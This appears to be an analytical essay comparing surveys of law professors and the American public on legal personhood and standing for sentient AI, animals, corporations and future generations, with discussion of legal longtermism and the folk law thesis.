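Law professors are much less willing than the public to grant a machine legal personhood, even though they know that a corporation can be a legal person. In the summer of 2021, Martínez and the legal scholar Kevin Tobia asked American law professors almost the same question about "persons" that Martínez and Winter put to the public. Martínez and Tobia (2023) report in *What Do Law Professors Believe About Law and the Legal Academy?* that only 6.5 percent endorsed personhood for at least some "artificially intelligent beings".

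Part of the disagreement between the public and legal scholars over sentient AI comes from the questions they were asked, and on some other points the two groups are closer than these figures suggest. A legislator who wanted to follow opinion may therefore not always have to choose between them.

### Two surveys of legal scholars

Martínez and Tobia emailed professors at fifty highly ranked law schools, and about 17 percent took part. Others joined through a public link, bringing the total to 667. Of these, 512 went on to the part about legal theory, which contained the question about persons. Roughly three quarters of the 667 described themselves as liberal and fewer than one in ten as conservative.

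In a separate survey, *Protecting Future Generations*, Martínez and Winter questioned 516 legal academics at leading universities around the English-speaking world. Most of the questions were about people not yet born, but some were about sentient AI. Just over a third of the academics thought there was a reasonable legal basis for letting a sentient AI, if one existed, bring a lawsuit. Martínez and Winter also report that the academics were less in favour of protecting sentient AI in general than of protecting animals or the environment. About 80 percent of the academics were at least somewhat liberal, according to Harris's summary of the survey for the Effective Altruism Forum.

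### Do lawyers and laypeople mean different things by "person"?

The table compares the US professors with the public. The professors' list left out the environment and defined the near future as the next 50 years instead of the next 100.

| Group | Public endorsing personhood | Professors endorsing | Professors opposed | Public minus professors (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans in the jurisdiction | 90.7% | 99.4% | 0.2% | −9 |
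| Humans outside the jurisdiction | 80.2% | 85.3% | 11.0% | −5 |
| Unions | 74.6% | 51.9% | 43.1% | 23 |
| Humans in the near future | 64.1% | 53.8% | 40.1% | 10 |
| Humans in the far future | 61.8% | 34.5% | 58.4% | 27 |
| Corporations | 54.0% | 40.3% | 54.5% | 14 |
| Non-human animals | 48.1% | 30.5% | 65.6% | 18 |
| AI ("sentient" for the public only) | 33.4% | 6.5% | 85.7% | 27 |

The public was more generous than the professors to every group except living humans. The public's figure for AI is about five times the professors', while its figure for every other group is less than twice theirs. In percentage points, though, the gap is as wide for far-future humans as it is for AI.

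Martínez and Winter considered whether the gap on AI arose because the wording of the surveys had a large effect or because lawyers and laypeople understand personhood in profoundly different ways. They found the second explanation more plausible because the professors and the public also disagreed about other groups, where the wording was almost identical.

This argument is reasonable for unions and animals, but the wording differed most for AI. The professors' version, unlike the public's, did not mention feeling, so a professor could well have been thinking of the software of 2021.

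The survey by Dreksler and colleagues gives a rough idea of how much this matters. Support for protecting an AI's welfare was about two to four times as high if the AI had subjective experience. If the word "sentient" had a similar effect on law professors, between 13 and 25 percent of them would have endorsed personhood. That is still below the public's 33 percent, but the gap could be as small as 8 points instead of 27. The estimate is crude because it applies answers about welfare to a question about personhood.

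The answers about corporations also weaken the explanation. Most of the professors rejected or leaned against corporate personhood, which they know the law already grants, so they cannot have been reporting what the word means in law. The question began with what the law *should* protect, and many of them probably answered based on who they think deserves protection.

The professors' politics may have lowered their figure for corporations, because conservative professors were more likely to endorse corporate personhood (a correlation of about 0.35) and few of the professors were conservative. Politics does not explain the result for AI. Liberals in the public survey were more favorable to AI personhood than conservatives, so a mostly liberal group of professors should have scored higher than the public, other things being equal.

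Careless answers account for a little of the gap. About 9 percent of the public did not endorse personhood even for humans in their own country, compared with fewer than 1 percent of professors. If all of those answers came from people clicking at random, and random clicking produces an endorsement half the time, then about 19 percent of the sample clicked at random and about 30 percent of the rest endorsed AI personhood.

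The professors do seem to apply the word "person" more narrowly than the public. They may understand the word differently, or they may understand it the same way but disagree about who qualifies. One question in each survey can't distinguish between these explanations. Martínez has since compared lawyers with non-lawyers on a much larger scale in *Traditional and Computational Canons* (2025), which put 180 disputes over wording to 4,533 non-lawyers and 2,373 lawyers. But that study examined how people read disputed language, not whom they think the law should protect.

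### The apparent match on the right to sue

Martínez and Winter found what looks like close agreement between the public and legal scholars on standing for sentient AI, with just over a third of each group in favor. They take this to suggest that lay intuitions "align well with legal ability to do so".

However, the academics judged what existing law allows, while the public judged what the law ought to allow. If 35 percent of tax lawyers think a deduction is legal and 35 percent of taxpayers think it ought to be, the matching percentages do not show that the two groups agree.

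The answers about future generations suggest that the match is a coincidence. According to Harris, more than two thirds of the academics saw some legal basis for people living in the next 100 years to sue, and more than half saw one for people living after that. Among the American public, only 44 percent and 41 percent thought these groups should have the right to sue. So the same comparison that shows a match for AI shows a gap of more than 20 points for the near future and around 10 or more for the far future.

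Describing the academics' answers as showing a "legal ability" to sue also overstates them. Most of the academics did not see a basis for a lawsuit by a sentient AI. Harris points out that no court has ever let future generations sue, although most of the academics saw a legal basis for such a lawsuit. A scholar who sees a legal basis for a claim may mean only that a lawyer could make a respectable argument for it.

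The ratings of general protection are better evidence that the two groups agree, because both answered the same question and rated sentient AI below animals and the environment.

### Is legal longtermism already common sense?

Experts and the public agree most clearly about people in the far future, and Martínez and Winter base a larger argument on this. Legal longtermism is the view that law and legal institutions ought to protect such people. In their article for Verfassungsblog, Martínez and Winter argue that most people already accept this principle, though its supporters have usually assumed that they must first persuade everyone else.

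The legal academics thought the law should protect far-future humans about three times as much as it does, compared with about two and a half times for the American public. In both surveys, respondents wanted far-future humans to have roughly as much protection as they thought living people have now. Of the academics, 74.5 percent agreed that there are feasible, predictable legal ways to influence the world at least 100 years ahead. For 1,000 years ahead, 40.9 percent agreed, which was still more than disagreed.

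Later work extends the claim beyond the English-speaking world. *Cross-Cultural Perceptions of Rights for Future Generations* (2025) covers 2,938 laypeople in ten countries, including Japan, Mexico and South Africa. They widely supported more legal protection for future people, and personhood and standing for some of them.

The legal academics may not know much about the distant future. They had more confidence in environmental law than in law as a whole, which Winter, in his interview with Hear This Idea, called one of the funniest results. Harris gives the figures as 55 percent and 41 percent for the period beyond 1,000 years. But environmental law is part of law, so if environmental law can help, law can. Winter and Martínez suspect the conjunction fallacy, a tendency to find a detailed claim more likely than a general one that includes it. They have suggested putting such questions to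 professional forecasters, which seems right, since legal education doesn't teach people to make predictions about the distant future. The academics also counted national constitutions among their favourite tools, although these last only about 17 years on average.

A reader who commented on the Verfassungsblog article made the related objection that if legislators cannot predict what will harm future people, they cannot define a violation and can write only a mission statement. The reader's example was Article 20a of the German constitution. Winter is more optimistic about Germany. He thinks constitutional protections that grew out of environmental rights have worked best in practice, and named the German and Brazilian constitutions as possible examples.

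The same reader doubted that future people will share our values, citing changes in views of homosexual relationships and drugs. Winter prefers broad constitutional wording partly because later generations can interpret it more generously. Such wording helps when values change, but it also gives its drafters little say in what it comes to protect.

A more serious problem with acting on these results is that respondents faced no trade-offs, since they could raise one group's rating without lowering another's. Support was also weaker on more specific questions. Fewer than half of the public would let far-future humans sue, and most of the US professors opposed counting them as persons. The ten-country study partly addresses the lack of trade-offs, since its respondents put future people's interests ahead of present people's in some lawmaking scenarios.

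Martínez and Winter limit their claim to abstract principles, and they see turning those principles into policy as the remaining task. Yet they end by calling legal longtermism "a democratic mandate", which is a much stronger claim, because voters give a mandate for a programme, usually with some idea of what they would have to give up for it.

People who share the goal can still reject the means. Luísa Cristina Pinto e Netto, in *Resisting the Allure of Future Generations' "Rights"*, accepts that protecting the planet for later generations is urgent, but questions whether it is plausible or desirable to treat them as holders of fundamental rights today. Gregory and Maheshwari object to longtermist institutions that would shield decisions from voters and privilege future people over present ones. They think a state that adopted enough of these features might still hold elections but would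 no longer be accountable to its people. Public approval of the goal in a survey does not refute these objections.

### The folk law thesis and the case for experts

All of this matters to the law only if lay opinion should influence it. The folk law thesis is the view that ordinary people's judgments should inform legal doctrine and policy. It comes from experimental jurisprudence, which uses surveys and experiments to study law and legal concepts.

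Researchers in the field do not have to accept the thesis. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Experimental Jurisprudence* describes a more modest conception of their work. Legal philosophers have long appealed to shared understandings and ordinary concepts, and researchers can use surveys to check whether people do share them. If a philosopher wrote that everybody considers sentient creatures to be persons, the 48 percent figure for animals would be evidence against that claim, whether or not the law should reflect that figure.

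The argument for giving public opinion more weight is mainly democratic. The public has to live under the law, and in a democracy the law is supposed to be accountable to the public. The doctrine of fair notice, which Martínez raised in his work on legalese, also supports this. If a statute protected "persons" without defining the word, and a court read it very differently from the public, the court would be enforcing a rule that few people knew existed.

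The democratic argument is weaker when deciding how to treat a group that has no vote, because most people's opinions about that group may reflect their own interests. Winter said in his interview that liberal democracies rely on courts to protect political minorities, so litigation might serve future people better than lobbying legislators. This is compatible with the folk law thesis as long as the public is sympathetic, as it seems to be towards future people. The two ideas could conflict for sentient AI, because a court protecting an unpopular minority would have to discount the public opinion that it should consult under the folk law thesis.

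Martínez and Tobia also present the opposing case, for giving weight to experts, drawing on the law professor Ilya Somin. In most fields, a consensus of experts is some evidence of the truth, and they see no reason why law should be different. Some theorists hold that what the law is depends on what legal officials accept, so if professors count as officials, their consensus partly determines the law. Professors also train lawyers and sometimes change the law themselves, as Catharine MacKinnon did when the US Supreme Court adopted her argument that sexual harassment is a form of sex discrimination. Because of this influence, professors' opinions can help predict how the law will change even when those opinions are wrong.

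Felipe Jiménez, who wrote the chapter *The Limits of Experimental Jurisprudence*, has argued elsewhere that legal scholars and practitioners contribute to the content of the legal system. If so, surveying laypeople is the wrong way to find out what "person" means in law, just as surveying passengers is the wrong way to find out what a pilot means by "stall".

Expertise in what the law is does not obviously extend to what it should be. Law professors cannot find out whether a machine's pain ought to count by consulting legal sources. Martínez and Tobia also acknowledge that the legal academy does not represent the American population. More than four fifths of their participants were white, and at least two thirds were men.

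### What Martínez himself thinks

In their article on sentient AI, Martínez and Winter write that the weight of lay opinion depends on how democratic or technocratic one's view of law is. Martínez does not commit himself to the folk law thesis there, but their call for more protection depends on it. A reader who rejects the thesis can therefore accept all the article's figures and still see no reason to change the law.

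Martínez makes a stronger claim for expert opinion. He and Tobia argue that if professors strongly support a view, that is a prima facie reason in its favour, one that counts unless something outweighs it. This too depends on a condition, that professors are experts about legal theory, and they add that the survey should not completely resolve hard questions.

Martínez is less guarded about future generations. The "democratic mandate" in the Verfassungsblog article is unconditional. In *The Intuitive Appeal of Legal Protection for Future Generations* (2023), Martínez and Winter say that the agreement between experts and laypeople has implications for the "validity" of legal longtermism as a theory of law. He may be less guarded here because both groups think the law should do more, so he does not have to choose between them.

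Martínez would have to choose between the public and the law professors on whether far-future humans are persons, since most of the public endorsed this and most of the professors opposed it. The choice currently matters less for sentient AI because neither group came near a majority for AI personhood, although the professors have not yet answered the question about sentient AI specifically.
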